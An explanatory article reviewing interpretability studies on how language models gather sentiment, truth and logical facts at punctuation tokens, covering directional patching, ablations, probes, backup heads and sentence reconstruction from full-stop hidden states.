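Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran this kind of test on commas and full stops in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They found that small language models collect the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation after it and then use the information stored there, a pattern they call the summarization motif. This is an early result, mostly from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), adds a check on six other models with up to about seven billion parameters.

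### A direction for sentiment

To look for sentiment at a comma, Tigges and colleagues needed a measure that works at any token. They measured the sentiment of a hidden state $h$ as its dot product $h \cdot d$ with a direction $d$, a vector of length 1. High values mean positive sentiment and low values negative.

They looked for the direction with prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", in positive and negative versions. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average hidden state at negative adjectives from the average at positive ones. The most elaborate, distributed alignment search, adjusts the direction until swapping only the part of the hidden state that lies along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. That swap, called directional patching, replaces $h$ with

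$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d + (h_{\text{other}} \cdot d)\,d,$$

where $h_{\text{other}}$ is the hidden state from the prompt with the opposite sentiment. Everything in $h$ that is perpendicular to $d$ stays as it was.

In Pythia-1.4b, directional patching in a single layer reversed the answer for all the film prompts. It also reversed the answer for 53.5% of pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews that was not used to find the direction. Patching along a random direction reversed none of the film prompts and 0.6% of the review pairs.

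The evidence for a single sentiment direction is stronger in some models than in others. Clustering, a linear probe and the difference of averages gave directions with cosine similarities above 0.95 in the first layer of Pythia-2.8b. In Gemma-2b, the clustering and probe directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.46.

The direction also reflects context. In GPT-2 small, the word "fail" in "You never fail" starts out negative and becomes positive after a few layers. Tigges and colleagues found this kind of reversal in nearly all of 27 examples with negation.

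### Nine attention heads and the word "movie"

To complete the film prompt, GPT-2 small could attend from the last token, "is", straight to "incredible" and "enjoyed". Some of its heads do this, but others take the sentiment from the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Tigges and colleagues traced the route with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They identified nine heads in the model's twelve layers, which they number from 0 to 11:

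- Three heads in layers 6 and 7 attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and the verb, and write their sentiment into the hidden state at "movie".
- Three heads in layers 8 and 9 attend from "is" to "movie" and pick up the sentiment there. One of them also attends to the adjective.
- Three heads in layers 10 and 11 attend from "is" directly to the adjective and the verb.

The sentiment therefore reaches "movie" early enough for later heads to use it, but this route carries only part of the effect. Changing what two of the writing heads sent along this route shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. The second "movie" is the noun the model is about to describe, and it comes just before the last token, not at the end of a sentence. This example is therefore more about collecting information on a thing than summarising a sentence at its end.

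### Commas in a story about a party

The mood stories are a harder task that involves punctuation. In one story, a sentence reads "Carl hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", and the next gives Jack the opposite preference. Both are then invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very". The measure is the model's score for "excited" minus its score for "nervous". Because one character likes parties and the other hates them, the model has to connect the preference to the right name. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do so.

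In that model, the information seems to travel in two steps. Heads at the second "Jack" and at "feels" attend mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". Later heads at "very" attend to "Jack" and "feels".

Tigges and colleagues measured how much commas and full stops contribute by patching the value vectors at those positions. They first froze the attention weights so that the measured effect would reflect only the information the punctuation carries, and not a change in how much attention it receives. Suppose an attention head gives a comma a weight of 0.5, and patching changes the comma's value from 2 to −2. With frozen weights, the comma's contribution changes from 1 to −1. If the weight also fell to 0.1, the contribution would change only from 1 to −0.2, which would understate the comma's importance.

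They made three swaps. The first covered the whole phrase, including its punctuation. The second covered only the words before the comma and kept the value vectors at the commas and full stops unchanged. The third covered only the two commas and two full stops.

| Model | Whole phrase | Words before the comma | Commas and full stops | Punctuation relative to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
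| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

The figures are changes in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the preferred answer reversed on average. In Pythia-2.8b, four tokens with no sentiment of their own mattered as much as the words that state the preference. The 2023 version attributes the −37% to the commas alone, but the published version clarifies that it includes the full stops, so the effect of the commas alone is unknown.

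Results from the other six models support the basic finding, although the size of the effect varies a lot. The two partial effects add up to the full effect in Pythia-2.8b but fall well short of it in most of the others. In Qwen-7b they total −68%, compared with −145% for the full effect. The difference may come from an interaction between the two, or from tokens that neither partial swap covered, possibly those in the second half of each sentence, where "avoids" or "joins" repeats the preference after the comma. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) separates the necessity of punctuation from its sufficiency, which these swaps do not.

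The punctuation seems to matter more when more text follows it. In another version of the story, Tigges and colleagues ended the preference sentence right after "parties" and added irrelevant text about hats and bicycles. The ratio of the effect of patching the full stops to the effect of patching the phrases was 0.29 with no added text, 0.63 with 10 added tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

The ratio can rise because the full stops matter more or because the phrases matter less. If the effect of the full stops had stayed at 20% while that of the phrases fell from 69% to 17%, the ratio would have risen by about the same amount. In both cases, the model relied more on the full stops relative to the phrases. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts. That is plausible, but current models process thousands of tokens, so I would not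 extrapolate much from a distance of 22.

### Commas in real film reviews

The mood stories all follow one template. For more natural text, Tigges and colleagues used reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and checked whether Pythia-2.8b scored a positive or a negative answer higher. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, with the answer among its ten most likely next tokens. Accuracy therefore started at 100%.

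They then used directional ablation, which removes what is specific to a review along the sentiment direction and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d + m\,d.$$

Here $m$ is the average of $h \cdot d$ over the dataset. If $d$ is (1, 0), $m$ is 0.5 and a comma's hidden state is (3, 1), the ablated state is (0.5, 1). This ablated state is closer to normal hidden states than a vector of zeros would be.

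| What the ablation removed, in every layer | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | 71% |
| Random directions, all tokens | over 99% | under 1% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 18% |
| Whole hidden state, commas only | 81% | 17% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the model started 50 points above that. Removing the direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 points, or 76% of that margin, and removing it at the commas lowered it by 18 points, or 36%. The second drop is 18/38, or 47%, of the first, which is the basis for the claim that the commas carry almost half of the effect.

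Measured by logit difference, however, the commas account for only 18/71, or 25%. Accuracy drops only when an answer changes from right to wrong, so the size of the drop depends on how many reviews the model had only narrowly classified correctly. Tigges and colleagues describe the logit difference as the more sensitive measure. "Between a quarter and a half" is a fairer summary than "almost half", and it applies only to comma-containing reviews that the model already classified correctly.

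In the last row of the table, replacing the whole hidden state at each comma with the average hidden state at commas hurt performance about as much as removing the sentiment direction alone. Most of what the commas contribute to this task therefore seems to lie along that direction.

A comparison with other neutral words would have made the result stronger. Testing random directions rules out that any small change to the hidden states breaks the model, but it doesn't show that commas differ from other neutral words. Removing the sentiment direction at "the" or "and" might also have reduced accuracy, since those tokens can gather sentiment from earlier words.

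### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a similar pattern for truth in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their prompts give two labelled examples and then a statement to judge, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true. They copied one hidden state at a time from the true run into the false run and measured how far the model's output moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

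In the 13-billion-parameter model, three groups of hidden states had an effect. Two, at the city's name in early layers and at the final position in late layers, follow from the architecture. The third was at "Canada" and the full stop after it, which are the same in both prompts.

Because the prompts differ only in the city, the full stop could be passing on the city's name rather than whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark therefore tested whether the model represents truth similarly across topics. They computed a direction from the average hidden states of true and false statements about cities, including negated ones. They then added it to the third group of states while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'."

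Adding the direction to false statements scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter model, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model is as confident that a false statement is true as it is for a true statement. Subtracting the direction from true statements scored 0.97 and 0.95, and city names can't explain either result.

Plausibility might explain some of this result, though. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, still scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. For the Spanish statements, truth and the probability the largest model assigns to the text correlate at 0.95, so the two are hard to separate.

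The experiment also gives another example of decoding accuracy failing to predict how much a direction affects the model's output. A logistic regression probe trained on the same city statements classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference of averages did. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the probe's direction scored only 0.33, compared with 0.85 for the difference of averages.

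The largest model was less consistent. Patching found truth information at the closing punctuation for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words. But adding the truth direction to this group of states also worked on the Spanish statements. Later layers may respond to truth information at the full stop even when the model normally gets it from elsewhere, or the information may be spread over several states, which patching one state at a time would miss.

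Reading truth at a full stop avoids mixing it with the difference between two words. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." Both sentences end in the same token when the full stop is included, but without it the last token is the answer itself. Without the full stop, a score on which chance is 0.5 averaged 0.534 across six models before the first layer, when the models could not yet have computed anything about truth.

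Vicidomini found a truth signal in small models from several families when statements ended with a full stop. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction ranked the true statement above the false one in 94% of 45 pairs of common facts, but in 79% of 250 pairs from a harder dataset. The model could complete only about a third of the harder facts correctly, so a weak signal at the full stop may mean that the model doesn't know the fact, rather than that it stores no summary of the sentence there.

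### The token that makes an answer right or wrong

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the assumption that the full stop carries the whole truth signal. In "Boston is in the US.", the statement becomes true or false at "US", and the model may not move that information to the full stop.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, offer evidence for this view from answers that models wrote. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They trained linear probes at different positions to predict whether the answer was correct, using two versions each of Mistral-7b and Llama 3-8b.

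| Task | Mistral, last token | Mistral, exact answer | Llama, last token | Llama, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Winobias (pronouns) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The table gives scores for the instruction-tuned versions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact answer scored higher in every case, though only slightly for Llama on trivia. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote its answer, peaked at the exact answer and rose again slightly towards the end.

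Orgad and colleagues' results mostly agree with those of Marks and Tegmark. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the exact answer is "Canada" and the full stop is the next token. Orgad and colleagues found that the token after the exact answer did about as well as the answer itself, so both studies find truth information at the deciding word and the token that follows. They disagree about longer texts, where the last token may be many words away from the claim.

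Marks and Tegmark changed hidden states and observed the effect on the model's judgement, while Orgad and colleagues only decoded information from them. Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills, which suggests there may be several kinds of truth signal.

Exact answer tokens are harder to find than full stops. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which builds on this work, used GPT-4o to locate them and reports 96.6% accuracy.

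### Newer and larger models

Later work on sentiment has mostly used probes. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis et al., 2025) compared probes on the last token with probes on several combinations of all tokens in three Llama 3 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the best combination classified Stanford Sentiment Treebank reviews with 96.1% accuracy, and a probe on the last token reached 95.3%. So for a single sentence, the last token holds nearly all the sentiment information that a probe can use.

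The gap was wider for longer film reviews (95.8% against 92.7%) and widest for distinguishing six emotions (86.9% against 68.9%). The best emotion result came from the earliest layer, where tokens have exchanged little or no information, so the probe was probably detecting emotional words. Di Palma and colleagues tried five ways of combining tokens and reported the best, which gives the combinations a slight advantage. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the emotion signal in Llama 3.2 1B grew steadily over the last five tokens of the prompt.

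The closest evidence from a much larger model comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers computed a direction in the model's activations for each of 171 emotion words. For eight user messages, they measured activations along these directions at the full stop near the end of the message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The values in the reply correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the full stop. The full stop seems to reflect mainly the user's emotion, while the colon seems to reflect the tone of the coming reply.

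Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 texts about two people with different emotions. When a text mentioned one of them again, the model's representation of that person's emotion at the new mention was weak in early layers and grew stronger in later ones. This resembles the second "Jack" in the mood stories, where the model collects Jack's preference before completing the sentence. But they did not patch the punctuation between the two mentions, so their result doesn't show whether the emotion information passed through it or came directly from the first description.

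Some information does not need to pass through punctuation. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tests arithmetic problems with sentences such as "Her friend gave her 13 more stickers." Replacing the hidden states at every token in the tail of the sentence changed the answer in 0.1% of cases, while replacing the state at the number changed it in 91%. Unlike a number, the sentiment or truth of a sentence usually depends on several words, so a model may gain more from combining them once and storing the result. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) even reconstructs whole sentences from the hidden state at the full stop.

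## Facts and rules in logic problems

A logic problem depends on several sentences, so a model could benefit from summarising each one at its full stop, much as smaller models collect sentiment at commas. Chauhan and Geiger (2024) report in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens* that a small model trained on such problems gathers crucial information about sentences and rules at full stops. Later experiments support such a summary in two small models, but only at one depth. The most quoted result, that punctuation is both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, provides little evidence about full stops.

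### One prompt, three interventions

That result comes from *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026). Like Chauhan and Geiger, they used RuleTaker, a dataset of short problems that each contain facts, rules and a question. In an example from Ai2, the research institute that created RuleTaker, nails are made of iron, anything made of iron is metal, and metals conduct electricity. The answer to "Nails conduct electricity?" is true. If the rule makes iron an insulator instead, the answer becomes false, so a model can't rely on what it learned about nails in training.

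Chauhan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) on logic problems with three possible answers: true, false or unknown. Fine-tuning on the task raised accuracy from 27% to 96% for GPT-2 small, from 44% to 93% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 45% to 96% for Gemma-2.

The table shows how the interventions would change the hidden states for one short prompt. A 0 marks a vector of zeros, and X marks the hidden state of the full stop in "Ben is purple."

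| Intervention, after one layer | Hidden states that the next layer receives |
|---|---|
| None | Harry is tall . Tall people are round . Is Harry round ? |
| Zero only the punctuation | Harry is tall 0 Tall people are round 0 Is Harry round 0 |
| Zero everything else | 0 0 0 . 0 0 0 0 . 0 0 0 ? |
| Swap the first full stop | Harry is tall X Tall people are round . Is Ben purple ? |

Chauhan and colleagues call the punctuation necessary if accuracy collapses when it is set to zero, and sufficient if accuracy stays high when everything else is set to zero. The swap also needs a new question: is Ben purple? The answer is nowhere else in the prompt, so the right answer without the swap is "unknown", and a change to "true" suggests that the full stop carried the information in the sentence about Ben.

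Full stops and question marks together were necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

### The question mark comes last

The question mark is the last token of the prompt, so after the final layer it is necessary and sufficient by construction. Zeroing it there gives the model the same vector for every problem.

GPT-2's results fit this explanation. When Chauhan and colleagues tested the two kinds of punctuation separately, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in each of the last five layers (7 to 11, counting from 0). The main result therefore doesn't require a summary at any full stop. It shows that the last position contains all the information needed for the answer by layer 7, with four layers remaining.

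The same reasoning makes DeepSeek's results puzzling. After a model's final layer, punctuation should be both necessary and sufficient if the model decodes its answer from a punctuation mark, and neither if it doesn't. But in DeepSeek, punctuation was sufficient in the last layer and necessary only in the first. The accuracy measure may partly explain this. A model that always receives the same vector always gives the same answer, which is right for every problem with that label. If the label is common, punctuation can look unnecessary even when it is necessary.

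In GPT-2, keeping only the full stops after layer 7 also gave high accuracy, which Chauhan and colleagues interpret as a sign that information moves from the full stops to the question mark in that layer. This result is hard to explain because the full stops in the facts and rules come before the question, so the causal mask prevents them from containing anything about it. With the question's own tokens set to zero, the model should have no information about the question. Perhaps some questions also ended in a full stop, or the answer is often easy to guess from the facts and rules alone.

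### What a vector of zeros does

The full stops seem to matter more in GPT-2's early layers. Zeroing only the full stops made accuracy collapse in each of layers 0 to 4, which suggests that they hold the facts and rules at this stage.

But in layer 4, keeping only the question mark's hidden state also gave high accuracy, so that state was enough for the right answer. Zeroing the full stops leaves the hidden states of the question mark and all the words intact, yet the model still fails.

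Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the words "dilute" the question mark. To test this, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops, and kept a growing share of the other tokens, from one in 15 to four in five. Accuracy fell as the share rose, so missing information can't explain the decline. A mixture of normal vectors and zeros may disrupt attention more than a prompt that is almost entirely zeros. For instance, some heads may normally use full stops as attention sinks and draw on irrelevant words when the full stops are zeroed.

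Zero is also an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to quantify its effect. They compare a component's value $a$ on one prompt with its value on a matched prompt that has the opposite answer. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two values, replacing $a$ with a new value $v$ amounts to a dose of

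$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}.$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and a dose of −1 replaces one prompt's value with the other's. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones. The midpoint is 3, so zeroing the neuron on a true statement gives a dose of (0 − 3) / (4 − 3) = −3. This turns the signal for "true" into a signal for "false" three times as strong as normal, instead of removing it. If the two values were 4 and −4, the dose would be 0 and zeroing would remove the signal as intended. Ahmad and colleagues studied single neurons and similar small components. A whole hidden state has hundreds of entries or more, and setting them all to zero could give each one a different dose.

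Replacing a state with an average, or with the state from another prompt, removes less information than zeroing it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these replacements remove only the information that varies between prompts. Zeroing also removes the constant information, which for a full stop includes the fact that a sentence has just ended. In GPT-2, zeroing erases the token's position too, because the model adds it only once, before the first layer. DeepSeek and Gemma apply positional information in every attention layer, so zeroing probably does less damage in those models.

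Swaps also have limits. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that nearly any change to an internal component produces a combination of states the model would almost never encounter. It also distinguishes deleting information from "spoofing" it, where later parts of the model process the replacement as meaningful.

Zeroing the same number of ordinary words would have been a simple and useful control. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an equivalent control for attention heads. Removing the heads it had identified as important for deduction sharply reduced performance on two logic benchmarks, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. Without such a control, GPT-2's early collapse is weak evidence that full stops store facts.

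### The first full stop at layer 4

The swap experiment is better evidence because it uses the state of a real full stop, at a position that neither contains the differing words nor produces the answer. In GPT-2, the effect of swapping the first full stop peaked at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the new sentence was just above 20% in the earliest layers, rose to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back to about 20%. The swap had little effect in Gemma at any layer.

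Chauhan and colleagues also swapped all the words of the first sentence but not its full stop. This had a large effect in the early layers of all three models and a much smaller one in later layers. According to the 2025 version, *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, the effect in GPT-2 finished declining at the layer where the effect of the full stop peaked. In DeepSeek, the effect of the words also fell sharply at layer 4. Both versions suggest that the first few layers transfer information from the sentence to its full stop.

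Together, the decline and the peak at the full stop are decent evidence that part of the information takes this route. The decline alone wouldn't show this, since later tokens could have collected the information directly from the words. A swap after the last layer can't affect the answer, so DeepSeek's 20% is probably the rate at which it gives the expected answer even without a swap. If so, the swap at layer 4 changed about half of the answers it could have changed (40 of the remaining 80 percentage points).

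The two sentences in a swap also differ in more than one word. A summary would need to include both the name and the colour to answer "Is Ben purple?", but a full stop that contained only "Ben" might also make a model more likely to answer "true". Adding questions such as "Is Ben green?" would rule out that possibility.

The swap also casts doubt on the zeroing results for the early layers. Zeroing GPT-2's full stops was harmful from layer 0, but swapping the first one had its greatest effect only at layer 4, and swapping the second gave a similar pattern. Chauhan and colleagues had expected either a consistently strong swap effect or zeroing damage that built up gradually. The mismatch makes sense if zeroing in the earliest layers mainly removes what all full stops have in common, since a position no longer recognizable as a full stop may be unable to collect a summary. The comparison is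 imperfect because they zeroed every full stop but swapped only one at a time.

They tested rules by swapping the model's state at a single word. In "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the state at "happy" with the state at "great" from another prompt. GPT-2 gave the expected new answer in about 50% of cases when the swap was in the first layer, but in only about 5% from layer 6 on. In these later layers, the answer rarely depends on the state at that word, but the experiment doesn't show where the information went.

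For rules of the form "All blue things are nice", the rate never fell below about 40% in any layer of any model. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that models keep returning to such rules throughout. But this is true even in the last layer, where changing the state at "nice" can't affect anything. So 40% is more likely the rate when the swap has no effect, and in DeepSeek and Gemma, where the line is flat, the swap may have had no effect at all.

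### Why GPT-2 might differ from the other two

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with short context windows have to compress information early. They write that GPT-2 has the shortest window, followed by DeepSeek and then Gemma, which would match the order of the punctuation effects. But their own comparison of the models lists windows of about 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 16,000 for DeepSeek and 8,000 for Gemma. Model size does match the order of the effects, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

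The models also differed in their training. Fine-tuning changed all of GPT-2's weights, while DeepSeek and Gemma were trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Full fine-tuning on problems whose facts and rules all end in full stops might have taught GPT-2 to store information at the full stops. Untuned GPT-2 performed too poorly on the task for a useful before-and-after comparison, but fine-tuning all three models the same way would be a reasonable test. Other Gemma models carry some sentiment information at punctuation, so the negative result for Gemma may not extend beyond this task and training method.

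### Propositional logic without fine-tuning

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct without fine-tuning or zeroing. They used symbolic problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". Here C is true, but changing B to True makes C false.

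The dataset covers 11 logical rules and has 20,000 such pairs with the facts first and 20,000 with the expression first. About half of the problems need an intermediate step. In all but 192 pairs, the two prompts differ only in the values of the facts.

For each model, the analysis included only the pairs it answered correctly in both versions. With the facts first, these made up 75% of pairs for Qwen3-8B, 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. A model guessing at random would get both versions right 25% of the time, so the samples for Llama and Mistral could include many lucky guesses.

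Chen and colleagues then patched hidden states from the original prompt into the altered one and measured how this changed the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. When the prompt gave the facts first, the effects moved through it as follows.

| Position | Layers with the main effect | Evidence of a summary |
|---|---|---|
| The value in a fact, such as "False" | early | none, because this is the word that differs |
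| The last token of the expression | middle | yes, because nothing forces an effect here |
| The last token of the query | late | little, because the answer comes next |

The middle step is the most informative because every token in the expression comes after the facts and could have carried the effect, but operators such as "or" had almost none. The information collected at the end of the expression in all four models, more strongly in some than in others.

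This doesn't establish whether the last token of the expression holds the result (that C is true) or just a copy of the changed fact, because the two change together in nearly every pair. Pairs with the same facts but different expressions could help separate them.

Reversing the order is a weaker check than it appears. If the expression comes first, its last token can't contain anything about the facts, and patching it has no effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they take the continued effects at the fact values and at the end of the query as confirmation that the pattern generalises. The architecture would produce those two effects in either order. (They also mention a closing instruction to answer with one word. If the patched prompts included it, the query was not quite the end of the prompt, and its late effect would be more informative than the table suggests.)

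Their analysis of attention heads is consistent with the middle step. They identified "transmission heads", which gather information within a fact or expression and pass it to the last token. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, replacing the outputs of 32 of these heads with averages lowered the probability difference by 0.51. Doing the same to 32 heads outside the identified groups raised it by 0.05. However, they selected the first set partly because removing those heads was harmful and drew the comparison heads from the rest, so the selection itself explains some of the contrast. In Llama the different groups of heads were hard to tell apart, and in Mistral even removing the comparison heads did serious damage.

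### Facts that stay in use

The original facts still matter after the model collects information at the end of an expression. Chen and colleagues found that patching the value of a fact in late layers, from layer 24 on in the Qwen3 models, still affected the answer. This is possible only if attention heads in later layers read from that token.

The late effect was larger for problems with an intermediate step. Among problems with the same number of steps, it also tended to be larger for rules that were harder for a model, with an average correlation of 0.45 across the eight combinations of model and order. The models may retrieve information from the facts again when the states at later tokens can't hold everything they need, though a correlation can't establish this.

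Some of the effect also moved to variable names in the middle layers. Chen and colleagues interpret this as variables in the expression looking up their values. But the signal was strongest when the expression came first, and in that order the causal mask prevents the expression from receiving information about the facts. The affected names must come after the changed fact, so this part of their explanation can't be right for that order.

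### Backup copies and claims of necessity

If a fact is available both at its own token and at the end of an expression, removing one copy may do little harm. Other parts of a model can also compensate for what is removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a well-studied case in which GPT-2 small must complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the name. Removing all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times the damage expected from the two groups' separate effects.

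A backup head of this kind can look irrelevant until the main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much harm removing each head does, first in the intact model and then with the main heads removed, and look for heads that do more harm in the second case. This identified the known backups much better than the best method that used only the intact model (0.94 against 0.67, where 0.5 is chance).

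The same approach could work for punctuation. Gemma's full stops might look unnecessary because the model can still attend to the facts themselves. Researchers could check whether a full stop holds a usable copy of a fact by corrupting the fact's words after their information has had time to reach the full stop, and then testing the full stop again.

Ahmad and colleagues explain this compensation differently, arguing that many apparent backups are active all along and reduce support for the answer. Suppose one component adds 5 to the logit difference, and another responds to it by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. Removing the first component also removes the opposition, so the total falls by only 3, although the component contributed 5. Of the 81 downstream components they tested in four models, 52 opposed the main signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. Under either explanation, the drop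 after an ablation can understate the removed component's contribution.

Redundancy can also exist within a single position. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for a small set of layers that could process the name well enough for the model to still answer "German". They replaced the states at the skipped layers with states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates.

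Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the processing to finish as early as it normally could. For 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, they found a different set of layers that also worked. These alternative routes finished much later, on average at layer 14 instead of layer 5 in Llama. The model may therefore be able to do without a layer that one route requires. They caution that it is unclear whether the model uses the later routes in ordinary runs or only when an intervention blocks the usual one.

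They also found that a single hidden state is often not enough. They took the state at the name from the layer where the answer first became available and used it in all later layers, while the earlier layers kept the states for the other person. Llama then failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56%. Later tokens seem to draw on the name at several layers, so patching one layer at a time can underestimate how much a position contributes. This could be true of full stops too, and swapping DeepSeek's first full stop in several layers at once might change more answers than the swap at layer 4 did.

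## Rebuilding a sentence from the vector at its full stop

Swapping hidden states tests whether a full stop stores one fact at a time, such as the sentiment of a clause, but doesn't show how much of the sentence is stored there. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a new network to reconstruct the whole sentence from only the hidden state at its full stop, and it made no mistakes on short sentences. They also found a formula that describes how one vector can record both the words and their order.

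### Reading the sentence back

McCoy and colleagues used seven language models, the largest of them Gemma-3-27b. From each model they took the hidden state at the full stop in the first layer, the last layer and three layers evenly spaced between them. For each layer they trained separate decoders, six-layer transformers that received only this vector and had to reproduce the text before the full stop. They counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word matched.

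| Text before the full stop | Example | Texts used for training | Exact matches on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb and object | The spy helped the poet | 81,920 | 100% |
| List of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness | 100,000 | typically above 85% |
| Sentences of varied structure | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer | 200,000 | typically above 50% |

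The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because 80 nouns and 16 verbs allow only 80 × 16 × 80 = 102,400 sentences. Identifying one of them takes about 17 bits, and even the smallest vector in the study has 1,600 entries. The lists are a harder test, since 300 nouns allow more than two trillion lists of five. The 50% score on the varied sentences is also better than it looks. A decoder that got each word right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce a twelve-word sentence without error only 54% of the time.

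The new decoders also worked at earlier layers, whereas Zhang and McCoy's probes used only the last layer. The information is therefore present early enough for later tokens to use it.

The decoders reproduced the simple sentences perfectly even from the first layer, where the full stop had attended to the words only once. Information about the words can therefore reach the full stop before the model has processed them much. Any attention head that spreads its weight over a sentence adds some information about every word to the full stop's hidden state, and a well-trained decoder may be able to separate the words again. Training the same decoders on a language model with random weights would show how much of the reconstruction is possible without anything the language model learned in training.

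### How one vector can keep word order

A model can't record a sentence just by adding up vectors for its words. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "chase" is (0, 1) and "dogs" is (3, 1). The sum is (4, 4) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

Paul Smolensky, one of the study's four authors, proposed tensor product representations in the late 1980s. They solve this by pairing each word, called the filler, with its place, called the role. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of the filler vector by every entry of the role vector and arranges the results in a grid.

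Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. For "cats chase dogs", the grids for "cats" as subject and "dogs" as object add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For "dogs chase cats", they add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

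The two sentences now have different grids. Every entry mixes both nouns, but the nouns are easy to separate. In the first grid, adding the two columns and halving the result gives (1, 2), which is "cats", the subject. Subtracting the second column from the first and halving the result gives (3, 1), which is "dogs", the object.

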